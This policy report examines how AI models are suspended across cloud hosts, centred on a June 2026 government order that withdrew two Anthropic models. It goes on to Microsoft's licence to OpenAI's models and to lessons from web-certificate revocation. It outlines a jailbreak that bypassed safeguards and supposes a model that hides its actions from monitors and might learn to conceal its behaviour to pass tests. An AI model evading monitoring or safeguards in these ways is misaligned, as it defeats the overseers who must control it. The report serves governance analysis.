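A government can act quickly and still have to justify its order afterwards. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, a company would have to obey first and could then go to court. It is harder to decide how much evidence to require at the start. The bill requires an actual incident, while Commerce included no evidence in its letter to Anthropic. A better rule would probably let the government suspend a model for a few days based on written evidence, including test results, and require a court's approval to extend the suspension. The rule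 would also need to bind every company hosting the model, since an attacker could otherwise switch to another cloud while the developer complied.

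## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two models it had released three days earlier. The suspension is the best public evidence of how fast companies can stop a model across several channels. Anthropic, AWS and several companies that had built the public model into their products posted notices as it happened.

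On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic had announced an earlier Mythos model in April but declined to release it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available at launch on the Claude API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. It cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, according to Claude Marketplaces.

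### The first eleven hours

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time (21:21 UTC) on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At 00:50 UTC on 13 June, it posted a suspension notice covering the Claude API and its chat service, claude.ai. That time comes from a copy of the notice, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), kept by IsDown, a service that collects companies' status notices.

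AWS posted its own notice 36 minutes later. It told Bedrock customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) from Pingoru, a similar service.

Companies further down the supply chain followed. A reseller of AI model access stopped supplying Fable 5 at 02:25 because Anthropic and AWS had paused it, according to APIYI's *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026). Notion, which makes a workspace app, reported at 03:04 that it had disabled the model, according to Pingoru's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026). At 08:25, the web-hosting company Netlify told customers that requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). GitHub (2026) said it suspended Fable 5 in Copilot on 12 June but gave no time.

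| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 21:21 | Anthropic receives the order | – |
| 12 June, time unknown | GitHub suspends Fable 5 in Copilot | Under 10 hours |
| 13 June, 00:50 | Anthropic posts its suspension notice | 3 h 29 min |
| 13 June, 01:26 | AWS posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
| 13 June, 02:25 | APIYI stops supplying Fable 5 | 5 h 4 min |
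| 13 June, 03:04 | Notion reports that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 h 43 min |
| 13 June, 08:25 | Netlify reports failing requests | 11 h 4 min |

### When the model actually stopped

Most of these times are when companies posted notices, and the model may have become unavailable earlier or later. If Anthropic met its deadline of roughly 90 minutes, Fable 5 became unavailable on the Claude API by about 22:51 UTC, two hours before the status notice.

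Outside measurements are consistent with an earlier stop but don't establish exactly when it happened. thinkBOLD's *Claude Fable 5 Status* (2026) reports that a monitoring site, which tests the Claude API every five minutes, listed the model as offline since 12 June. If the site uses UTC, the model stopped before midnight UTC, less than two hours and 40 minutes after the order. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* reports that the programmer Simon Willison logged a last successful request before the model began returning error 404. A time-stamped log is better evidence than a company's notice because it records the model's last answer.

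AWS wrote in its notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access, but did not say whether it had finished doing so. It gave the notice the status "monitoring", which companies normally use once they have acted and are watching the result, so Bedrock had probably stopped serving the models by 01:26 or was about to.

Netlify's eleven hours are a poor measure of how long the model kept running, because requests had begun to fail before the company reported it, perhaps many hours before. GitHub's date is also imprecise, because 12 June in California did not end until 07:00 UTC on 13 June.

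The closing times can be even more misleading. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, after two days, although Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July. Notion kept its notice open until 22:08 UTC on 1 July, but Pingoru lists that moment as both the start and the end of the incident. A program that used only those two fields would record Notion as losing the model on the day it came back. Anthropic kept its own notice open for 19 days, making it the company's longest incident of the year, according to Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?*.

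### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Neither Google nor Microsoft recorded a shutdown time where customers would normally look for one. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the launches of Fable 5 on 9 June and Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, but have no entry for the suspension or the return. Google does announce planned shutdowns on that page. On 8 July, for example, it said it would shut down xAI's Grok 4.1 models six weeks later.

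Google Cloud's *Claude Fable 5* also lists a retirement date of "not sooner than June 8, 2027" for the model. That date did not guarantee customers a year's use, since the model was withdrawn after three days.

Microsoft did not add a note about the suspension to its launch announcement. The post described Fable 5 as "powering agents in GitHub Copilot", so Copilot's suspension of the model suggests that Microsoft or Anthropic had also stopped it on Foundry at around the same time. Anthropic may not have needed Microsoft's help, since it now operates Claude on Foundry and runs the Fable and Mythos models there on its own machines. If it used the same arrangement in June, it could have stopped the models on Foundry when it stopped them on the Claude API.

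The withdrawal extended to the cloud platforms. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that it was removing access for all users, and on 30 June it had yet to re-enable Fable 5 on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry. Microsoft made Claude in Foundry generally available on 29 June without Anthropic's newest model, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

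Knowing when Google stopped the model on its managed Claude service would be particularly useful because Google, like Amazon, runs the service itself, so Anthropic had to rely on Google to act. Without that time, the AWS notice is the only public measurement of a host stopping the model at the developer's request.

### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. Blocking by location would still have allowed access by foreign nationals in the United States.

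Business customers made the problem harder. When a company builds Claude into a product, Anthropic receives requests from the company's account, and the product's users may have no relationship with Anthropic. On Bedrock, even the company's account is with Amazon. Anthropic would have had to ask every customer to check the citizenship of its staff and users, then trust the answers. After the order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed such checks.

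Every mistake in checking users' nationality would also have put Anthropic at legal risk. It described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If a check had wrongly admitted one in a thousand of 100 million foreign users, 100,000 people would still have had access that the order forbade. Suspending the model for everyone was the only option that was certain to be lawful and that Anthropic could carry out that evening.

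### Running agents and fallback models

Many customers were using Fable 5 for agents, programs that send a model one request after another and act on each answer. Google advertised that the model could "work for days at a time" in an agent, so some tasks started in its first three days were probably still running when the order came.

Each new request from these agents named Fable 5 and failed once the host had removed the model, so nobody had to find and stop the agents one by one. An agent would halt mid-task unless its software could switch to another model, which might leave a company with, for example, half of its code converted to a new format. Neither Anthropic nor AWS explained in its notice whether answers already in progress were allowed to finish.

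The companies that had built Fable 5 into their products handled its absence differently:

| Product | What users got |
|---|---|
| Notion, custom agents | Automatic switch to Opus 4.8 |
| Notion, personal agent | Fable 5 unavailable |
| GitHub Copilot | Fable 5 suspended; other Claude models still available |
| Vercel's AI Gateway | Fable 5 suspended for all users |
| Netlify's AI Gateway | Failed requests |
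| APIYI | An error message and a suggestion to use other Claude models |

Of these, only Notion reported switching customers automatically. The switch kept their agents running, but on a weaker model. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 solved 69.2% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 80.3% for Fable 5. A Notion customer who missed the notice might have blamed a drop in quality on something else.

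Anthropic's chat and coding products can also move a request from Fable 5 to another model when a safety system blocks it. According to Anthropic, Claude API customers have to set this up themselves. A withdrawal produces a different error from a blocked request, so a customer's fallback has to handle both.

The fallback model, Opus 4.8, may have come under strain. Anthropic's status log shows elevated errors at 02:03 UTC on 13 June, 73 minutes after the suspension notice, according to IsDown. Errors returned for 42 minutes on 17 June, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). But Anthropic did not attribute either incident to the suspension, and Opus 4.8 had also had errors on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out. The suspension should also have freed some machines, though moving them to another model takes time.

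Some customers had to migrate twice in one week. Anthropic had scheduled the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 for 15 June, so a company that moved from Opus 4 to Fable 5 on launch day would have had to move again before Opus 4 shut down.

### Amazon as host, investor and tester

Amazon ran Fable 5 on Bedrock and had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify several software vulnerabilities, and their report on this led to the order.

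Anthropic did not name Amazon in its first statement. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. On 30 June it said the researchers were from Amazon, but wrote only that the government "became aware of" their report. Amazon presumably gave the report to the government.

Amazon earned money from Fable 5 on Bedrock and owned part of Anthropic, so it had a commercial reason to keep quiet. It is therefore less likely to have exaggerated the danger to hurt a rival, although it does develop its own models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails", so if the guardrails failed, the public would have the abilities of Mythos. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026) includes this argument in a collection of reactions.

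How far Sacks's argument applies depends on how much the bypass unlocked. Anthropic found that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, which much weaker models could also do. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, would have supported Sacks's case, but nobody had found one. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Commerce Department's testing centre later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

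Amazon's part in the discovery also makes the four-hour figure a less reliable guide to how quickly other hosts would act. When Anthropic asked AWS to stop the models, people at Amazon already knew about the bypass and had thought it worth reporting. Another host might have taken longer because it would first have had to ask what was wrong.

After the suspension, Amazon and Anthropic reviewed the report together. They are now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a technique by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first measure. Anthropic plans to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting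 up a team to watch for reports around the clock. A shared scale might have helped Amazon and Anthropic settle their disagreement before the government stepped in.

### The return

Mythos 5 came back first, for the US organisations that the government approved on 26 June. Checking a list of named organisations was much easier than checking every user's nationality, and Mythos 5 had few users to begin with.

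The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that access would begin returning the next day.

| Date | What returned |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Government approves Mythos 5 for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the Claude API, claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork |
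| 1 July, 22:08 UTC | Notion closes its incident notice |
| By about 7 July | Fable 5 available on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry |

Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 on the three clouds "as quickly as possible" but gave no dates. The last row is based on Noqta (2026), an article about the model's pricing that mentions the clouds in passing, so Fable 5 could have returned to any of them days earlier. Customers who used Fable 5 only through a cloud may have waited up to a week longer than those who bought it directly.

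Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic had trained it to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, which it blocked in more than 99% of cases. When it blocked a request, Opus 4.8 answered instead. But the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, so a product that a customer had tested on 10 June could behave differently in July under the same model name.

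Anthropic did not report retraining the model. A repair of this kind is relatively quick to install, but every service that runs the model needs it. That could explain why the cloud platforms restored access later than Anthropic's own products did, especially in the case of Bedrock, where Anthropic has no access to the machines.

### How an older model would have differed

Almost everything about the June case favoured a fast stop. The order was legally binding, and Anthropic faced criminal penalties for ignoring it. AWS said it acted to comply with the order, and Amazon had no obvious interest in resisting. The story was major news within hours, so companies that had missed Anthropic's notice were likely to hear about it anyway.

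A developer acting on its own test results would not have this legal pressure behind its request. AWS might want to see the evidence first, or ask whether it was allowed to break its promises to customers. A host that disagreed about the danger could take days to decide.

On the other hand, Anthropic was unprepared and didn't want to withdraw the models. The letter arrived late on a Friday without an explanation, and the hours in the timeline include the time Anthropic spent working out what the letter required before asking anyone else to act. A developer that chose to withdraw a model could warn the hosts, agree on a time, and prepare the notices in advance. A willing host might then stop serving the model within minutes.

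The model's age probably mattered most. Notion, GitHub, Netlify, Vercel and APIYI had made Fable 5 available to their own customers within three days, but few companies could have come to depend on it in that time. Most could return to the model they had been using the week before, and Opus 4.8 cost half as much. If Fable 5 had been available for a year, many companies would have rewritten their prompts for it, reserved capacity for it, and lost access to the older models. Some would have been using it in overnight jobs that nobody had checked for months.

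Any fine-tuned copies would have had to be found separately, because blocking requests for "claude-fable-5" might not have stopped a copy with a different name. The order applied to both models everywhere, so Anthropic could hardly have assumed that the copies were exempt.

Restoring those copies would also have taken longer. Anthropic tested its new classifier on Fable 5 itself, but fine-tuning can change how a model responds to dangerous requests and what its answers look like. Anthropic or the host would have had to check that the classifier still worked on each copy, or at least on a sample.

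No host had to destroy its copy of the weights in June, so everyone who served the models could switch them back on. Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify "recalling a commercial model", but the models were suspended rather than recalled. Customers had received only the models' answers, so they had no copies to delete. If a bank had downloaded a model to its own servers, Anthropic's notice at 00:50 would have been a request to the bank, and the model would have kept running until someone there acted on it.

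## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

In June, AWS acted within hours when Anthropic asked it to stop serving Fable 5, and a government order gave AWS little basis to object. Without such an order, OpenAI would find it harder to stop one of its models on Azure if it had only its own test results to support the request. Microsoft might be able to refuse, because it holds a licence to OpenAI's models, runs them on its own machines and sells them itself.

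### Buying access and holding a licence

A licensee has permission to use the model itself, while a company that buys access gets only the model's answers. The licensee may hold the weights and the code that runs them, install both on its own machines, adapt the model, and build it into products it sells under its own name. Users of those products may have no contract with the developer.

Microsoft's position is unusual because it sells OpenAI's models to its own customers and also uses them in Copilot, its AI assistant. Microsoft (2025) described its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) for such products as "inclusive of model and infrastructure". Amazon also has a working copy of another company's model, Claude, for Bedrock, but it runs Claude for Anthropic's customers.

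If Microsoft lost its licence, it could no longer lawfully run OpenAI's models, but the weights would stay on its servers and remain usable until its staff deleted them.

To withdraw a model completely, Microsoft would also have to remove it from its own products, since it could retire the model from Azure's catalogue and still run it in one of them. Azure customers can look up which version their software uses, but someone using Copilot may not know which model is answering.

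### How the rights changed between 2019 and 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). In 2020, it obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an early large language model. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's lawyer listed this licence as a milestone while questioning the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2023), which had seen documents about the 2023 deal, likened the deal to OpenAI lending itself to Microsoft until Microsoft had made back more than it invested.

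Microsoft described its rights more fully in January 2025. They would last for the length of the contract, through 2030, and OpenAI's API would run only on Azure.

At that time, the rights could also have ended early. Microsoft would have lost its IP rights completely if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI that can match people at most kinds of work, according to Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise historic partnership*. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that OpenAI's board alone could declare that this had happened. On these accounts, OpenAI could once have ended the licence by its own decision, but this power would have been almost useless against an ordinary fault. To stop a model that invented test results, the board would have had to declare that OpenAI had built AGI, and Microsoft would surely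 have suspected a commercial motive.

The two companies replaced this arrangement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation and Microsoft's stake became roughly 27%. Under the new terms, as OpenAI (2025) described them, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

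OpenAI defined research as the confidential methods used to develop its models. The definition also covered models meant only for research or internal use. It excluded model weights, inference code and fine-tuning code, and OpenAI said Microsoft kept its rights to all three. With those, Microsoft has what it needs to run a released model without OpenAI's help and to change the model's behaviour by training it further.

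Lockwood, who summarised the agreement, found the line between research and everything else unclear, so if OpenAI found a fault in a released model, it might take the model back for internal study and argue that it now counted as research. The argument looks weak, because the definition depends on a model's intended use and Microsoft would already be selling this one. Even if the argument succeeded, Microsoft's rights could continue until 2030.

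In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the licence was still exclusive. Two months later they amended it. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032 but gave up exclusivity, and OpenAI could now offer all its products on any cloud. Willison (2026) traced the AGI clause through the companies' statements up to this amendment, which they announced without mentioning AGI.

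| Terms | How long the rights last | Exclusive? | Models | Research | Safety guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 licence, 2020 | Not stated in the trial report | Yes | GPT-3 | Not stated | Not stated |
| As described in January 2025 | Through 2030; reportedly ending at AGI | OpenAI's API only on Azure | Yes | Not described separately | Not stated |
| October 2025 | Models and products through 2032; research until 2030 or verified AGI | Yes, until AGI | Yes, including those after AGI | Yes, for a shorter period | "Appropriate" guardrails for models after AGI |
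| April 2026 | Models and products through 2032 | No | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Terms that an amendment doesn't change normally stay in force, so the research and guardrail terms may still apply. It isn't clear from the April announcement, a short list of changes, which older terms survived.

The loss of exclusivity also makes a complete withdrawal harder to arrange. OpenAI's newer models are on Bedrock as well as Azure, so OpenAI now has to get at least two large hosts to withdraw them.

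### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. The companies established its processes in 2021, according to a paper Microsoft wrote for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before either company deployed it further. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, and included results from adversarial testing where appropriate. Microsoft then separately reviewed the model as it would work inside a finished product.

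OpenAI told the same summit that the board approved decisions "by either party" to deploy such models. The board did not decide whether to train them. GPT-4 was the first model to qualify.

These rules should have applied to Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. Microsoft tested the unreleased model there in 2022, in a new version of Bing, without the board's approval, according to a letter that two members of the US Congress sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Warren and Trahan, 2024). Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters pressed the company. Windows Central, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, gave a similar account.

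OpenAI's own directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The summary also says that Altman failed to tell them about the test in India.

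Microsoft's admission makes the basic facts of the India test fairly certain. The test shows that an approval rule can do little when one party already has the model and the machines to run it. Microsoft did not need the board to give it access, and the board could hardly object to a test it didn't know about. A rule requiring Microsoft to stop a model would also depend on Microsoft's compliance. Both companies also described the board as a check before release, which is different from a power to withdraw a model already in use.

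It is unclear whether the joint board still exists. OpenAI cited it in a letter to senators in July 2024, and Warren and Trahan then asked what its threshold was and how it reached decisions. Neither company mentioned it when announcing the October 2025 and April 2026 agreements. Each company also has its own review procedure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of its board of directors oversees those decisions. Microsoft describes a "central pre-release oversight process". These procedures could exist alongside the joint board or have replaced it.

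### Whether OpenAI could make Microsoft stop

Suppose OpenAI's researchers find that a model sometimes hides its actions from monitoring software. OpenAI shuts the model down on its own API the same day and asks Microsoft to do the same. Microsoft's engineers review the evidence, consider the behaviour rare, and decline.

No published term lets OpenAI recall a model. The closest is "appropriate safety guardrails", but in the October 2025 announcement that phrase qualifies Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI, so it might not cover the model being withdrawn. OpenAI also didn't explain who decides which guardrails are appropriate. Guardrails usually mean filters, monitoring and limits on use, and Microsoft could argue that it had added enough of them to keep the model running.

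OpenAI also could not switch off the machines that run Microsoft's copies of its models, so it could not interrupt Copilot that way. The copies do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates, and they appear to have nothing like the heartbeat that keeps Google's on-premises Gemini servers running. OpenAI, however, depends on Microsoft's machines. In January 2025, OpenAI's API ran on Azure, and that October OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Although OpenAI can now use other clouds, Microsoft may still own many of the machines behind OpenAI's own products, and it could physically interrupt part of OpenAI's service.

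OpenAI might threaten to end the licence. Commercial licences often allow this after a serious breach that the licensee fails to correct, but the companies have not published their terms on termination. Running a licensed model would not in itself be a breach. OpenAI would first need a clause that obliged Microsoft to stop when OpenAI reported a safety problem, and it could then ask a court to enforce that clause without ending the agreement. Termination would also be far out of proportion, because Microsoft and all its customers would lose every OpenAI model, including those with no known fault. The expert panel would not help either, since its announced task was to verify AGI, not to judge faults.

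A dispute could easily outlast the emergency. Microsoft and OpenAI have not published a procedure or a deadline for resolving one, and their commercial disagreements have taken months. In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI agreed that AWS would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft "made some noises about disputing" the deal but did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and Microsoft and OpenAI announced new licence terms in April. Two months is quick for a renegotiation of that size, but it would leave a model that was helping attackers available for about as long as Anthropic's ordinary notice period. A court can issue an emergency order much faster, but OpenAI would have to show that it probably had a right to demand the withdrawal.

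OpenAI therefore has no publicly known way to force a stop, but Microsoft would usually have good reason to agree to one. It owns a large part of OpenAI, so a scandal over a model that both companies sell would hurt it as both an owner and a seller. It would also take a considerable legal risk by ignoring a written warning from OpenAI if a customer then suffered the harm described. With clear evidence, Microsoft would probably stop the model the same day under its own right to retire models in an emergency.

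Microsoft's income could influence its judgement in the harder cases, where the evidence is mixed. It had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through its relationship with OpenAI, according to testimony reported by Quartz. In April it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, so it presumably keeps what Azure customers pay for OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore gives up less by asking for a withdrawal on Azure than Microsoft does by agreeing to one. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap, according to Axios, so a withdrawal that reduced OpenAI's sales could also reduce Microsoft's income.

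Microsoft might offer to repair the model instead. It has rights to the fine-tuning code and could train out the unwanted behaviour, or put a filter in front of the model. This might be a sensible compromise if customers depended on the model, but OpenAI can't see prompts on Azure and would have to trust Microsoft's tests. The training might also teach the model to hide the behaviour better, so that it passed the tests without being fixed.

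If Microsoft agreed to withdraw an OpenAI model, it would still have to decide whether to withdraw any models it had built from that model. The October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to use OpenAI's IP to develop AGI, subject to limits on computing power until OpenAI declared AGI. A model built from OpenAI's weights could have inherited the original's fault, and a request that named only the original would leave the new model running.

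| Issue | What the companies have made public | What remains confidential or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the licence | Models and products through 2032 | Grounds for ending it earlier |
| Weights | Microsoft has rights to weights, inference code and fine-tuning code under the October 2025 terms | Any duty to delete them |
| Safety | "Appropriate" guardrails for models after AGI, in October 2025 | What the guardrails are, who judges them, and whether the term survived April 2026 |
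| Recall | No right announced | Whether the contract contains one |
| Joint review | The Deployment Safety Board approved releases above a capability threshold | Whether it still exists, and whether it could reverse an approval |
| Disputes | A panel to verify AGI, in October 2025 | How the companies settle other disputes, and how quickly |

The unpublished terms in the right-hand column may well include an agreement on what to do about a dangerous model. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety board in 2021, and firms rarely publish such clauses. But customers can't plan around a term they haven't seen, and a regulator that assumed it existed could be badly wrong.

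### When Microsoft stops first

Microsoft doesn't appear to need OpenAI's permission to withdraw a model from Azure, and it scheduled GPT-4o's retirement there for an earlier date than OpenAI's own. Under the April terms Microsoft announced, Azure gets OpenAI's new products before other clouds, unless Microsoft can't provide the features they need and chooses not to. This provision covers a product's launch, but the companies announced no minimum period for which Microsoft must keep a model afterwards.

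If Microsoft's staff discovered a fault before OpenAI did, they could therefore act alone. OpenAI's reputation might suffer a little, but customers could move to OpenAI's own API or, since April, to another cloud. Customers with a fine-tuned copy on Azure would have more trouble, because they would have to train it again elsewhere, and OpenAI no longer accepts new users on its self-serve fine-tuning service.

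The freedom to move to another cloud also makes withdrawal from Azure less effective as a safety measure. While OpenAI's API ran only on Azure, Microsoft had some influence over every large outlet for the models. Now an attacker whose requests failed on Azure could send them to Amazon's Bedrock. To get the model withdrawn there too, Microsoft would have to persuade OpenAI that the fault was real, and OpenAI would then have to persuade Amazon, unless OpenAI's contract let it require the withdrawal.

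Google could face a similar problem with Apple, which uses Google's Gemini technology on servers that Apple runs. If Google found a fault, closing its own Gemini service would not stop the copies on Apple's servers. Google would need a contractual right to make Apple act, or Apple's agreement. Apple would also have to work out which of its features depended on the faulty model, since iPhone owners deal with Apple and would be unlikely to know.

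## Certificate revocation and remote removal of software

Some companies have much longer experience than AI developers of disabling products that customers already have. Web certificate issuers can declare certificates invalid after selling them, and Amazon, Google and Apple can disable books or apps on customers' devices. All of them have had to do so quickly, and the results show what a recall depends on.

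### What a web certificate does

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server sends it a certificate, a small file that links the bank's domain name to a public key. The server proves that the certificate is its own by using the matching private key, which the bank keeps secret, so an attacker who copies only the certificate can't do the same.

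A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities. They accept a certificate if its signature traces back to one of them, the domain name matches, and the expiry date hasn't passed.

A certificate can become unsafe to trust before it expires. A thief may steal a bank's private key, or a certificate authority may issue a certificate for the bank's domain to a stranger. The authority can then revoke the certificate, but this doesn't change the file or invalidate its signature, so browsers will still accept it until they receive notice of the revocation.

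### Lists, status checks and short lifetimes

The oldest way to tell browsers that a certificate has been revoked is a certificate revocation list (CRL). The certificate authority publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. The browser downloads the list and checks whether the certificate's number is on it. These lists can be very long, and a saved copy soon goes out of date.

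With an online status check, the browser instead uses OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol) to send one serial number to the authority's server, which replies "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer is fresher, but the visitor has to wait for it. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, wrote on his blog ImperialViolet (2012) that a successful check took a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second. The check also tells the authority which sites a person is visiting.

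Short-lived certificates remove the need to tell browsers that a certificate has been revoked. If a certificate lasts only a few days, the authority can refuse to renew it and let it expire. Browsers already check expiry dates, so this works even on a device that can't reach the authority. The site's owner needs software that fetches new certificates automatically, and a thief can still use a stolen certificate until it expires.

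### When the check gets no answer

A browser that gets no reply when it checks online whether a certificate has been revoked can load the site anyway (soft-fail) or refuse to load it (hard-fail). Most missing replies have an innocent cause, such as a fault at the certificate authority's server. Under hard-fail, that fault would cut visitors off from every site that used the authority. Browser makers also worried that people would switch to a less strict browser, according to Dark Reading's *Solving The SSL Certificate-Revocation Checking Shortfall*, so most chose soft-fail.

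Soft-fail gives little protection against attackers. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker normally has to intercept the victim's traffic, and anyone who can do that can probably block the status check too. Langley compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Google turned off Chrome's online checks for most certificates.

Google replaced online revocation checks in Chrome with a list that it sends to browsers in advance. Google collects certificate authorities' revocation lists, selects the most important entries, and distributes them daily through Chrome's automatic updates, as Langley explained in a later post on ImperialViolet (2014). An attacker can't defeat this by blocking one request during the attack. But the list is incomplete, so Chrome may accept a certificate that its authority has revoked. Mozilla (2022) planned to load fuller data into Firefox, which would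 let the browser enforce revocation without contacting the authorities' servers.

The industry's rules have moved the same way. In 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, voted to make online checks optional and revocation lists compulsory. Its rules bind the authorities much more tightly than the browsers. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* require an authority to publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation, but say only that those relying on a certificate "should" check it.

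### DigiNotar and the certificate missing from its records

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for ordinary websites and government services. According to *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder broke into DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. A routine test exposed the rogue certificates on 19 July. Over the next eight days, DigiNotar revoked those it could find and believed it had contained the problem.

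DigiNotar had missed one certificate, which covered Google's subdomains, including Gmail. From early August, an attacker used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. On 28 August, a Gmail user there posted a warning from Chrome. The browser had displayed it because it had an extra built-in check for Google's certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the following evening, 41 days after it first discovered the intrusion.

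Many of the victims' browsers had checked the certificate's status. DigiNotar's status server received requests about the rogue certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. But the certificate's serial number was missing from DigiNotar's records, and Prins (2011) explained in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* that, under the standard of the time, a status server would normally answer "good" for a number it had no record of. On 1 September, DigiNotar changed the server to answer "revoked" for any number not on a list of known valid certificates. The CA/Browser Forum has since banned nearly all authorities from answering "good" for a number they never assigned.

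Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with the logs. Without a complete list, the Dutch government withdrew its trust from DigiNotar as a whole on 3 September. Most browser makers that had not already done so followed. This blocked the rogue certificates that nobody had found, but also genuine ones. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

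Even then, some certificates stayed in use. DigiNotar's government certificates were valid until 28 September and most of the rest until 1 November. The Dutch tax administration kept using its own longer, after adding other security measures and accepting the remaining risk.

### Let's Encrypt and the million certificates it left alone

In 2020 Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates automatically, found a bug in its own software. The owner of a domain can publish a CAA record, which names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for that domain. Let's Encrypt had to check this record again if more than eight hours had passed since its first check. When a request covered ten domain names that needed a second check, the software checked one of them ten times, according to SC Magazine's *Bug prompts Let's Encrypt to revoke over 3M TLS certificates*. As a result, Let's Encrypt could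 issue a certificate for a domain even if the owner's CAA record forbade it.

Let's Encrypt confirmed the bug at 03:08 UTC on 29 February, stopped issuing certificates two minutes later, and had a fix running by 05:22, according to a notice from AUSCERT (2020), an Australian computer emergency team. By then the bug had existed for seven months, and 3,048,289 affected certificates were in use. Under industry rules, Let's Encrypt had until 03:00 UTC on 5 March to revoke them.

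Let's Encrypt planned to revoke 1,706,505 certificates by the deadline because it was confident the owners had replaced them. It also planned to revoke 445 that it treated as most urgent, because the domain owners' records forbade it to issue them. That left about 1.34 million, or 44% of the affected certificates. Let's Encrypt explained in *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) that revoking these could break a great many sites and alarm their visitors. Its certificates lasted only 90 days, so the last of them would expire by the end of May anyway.

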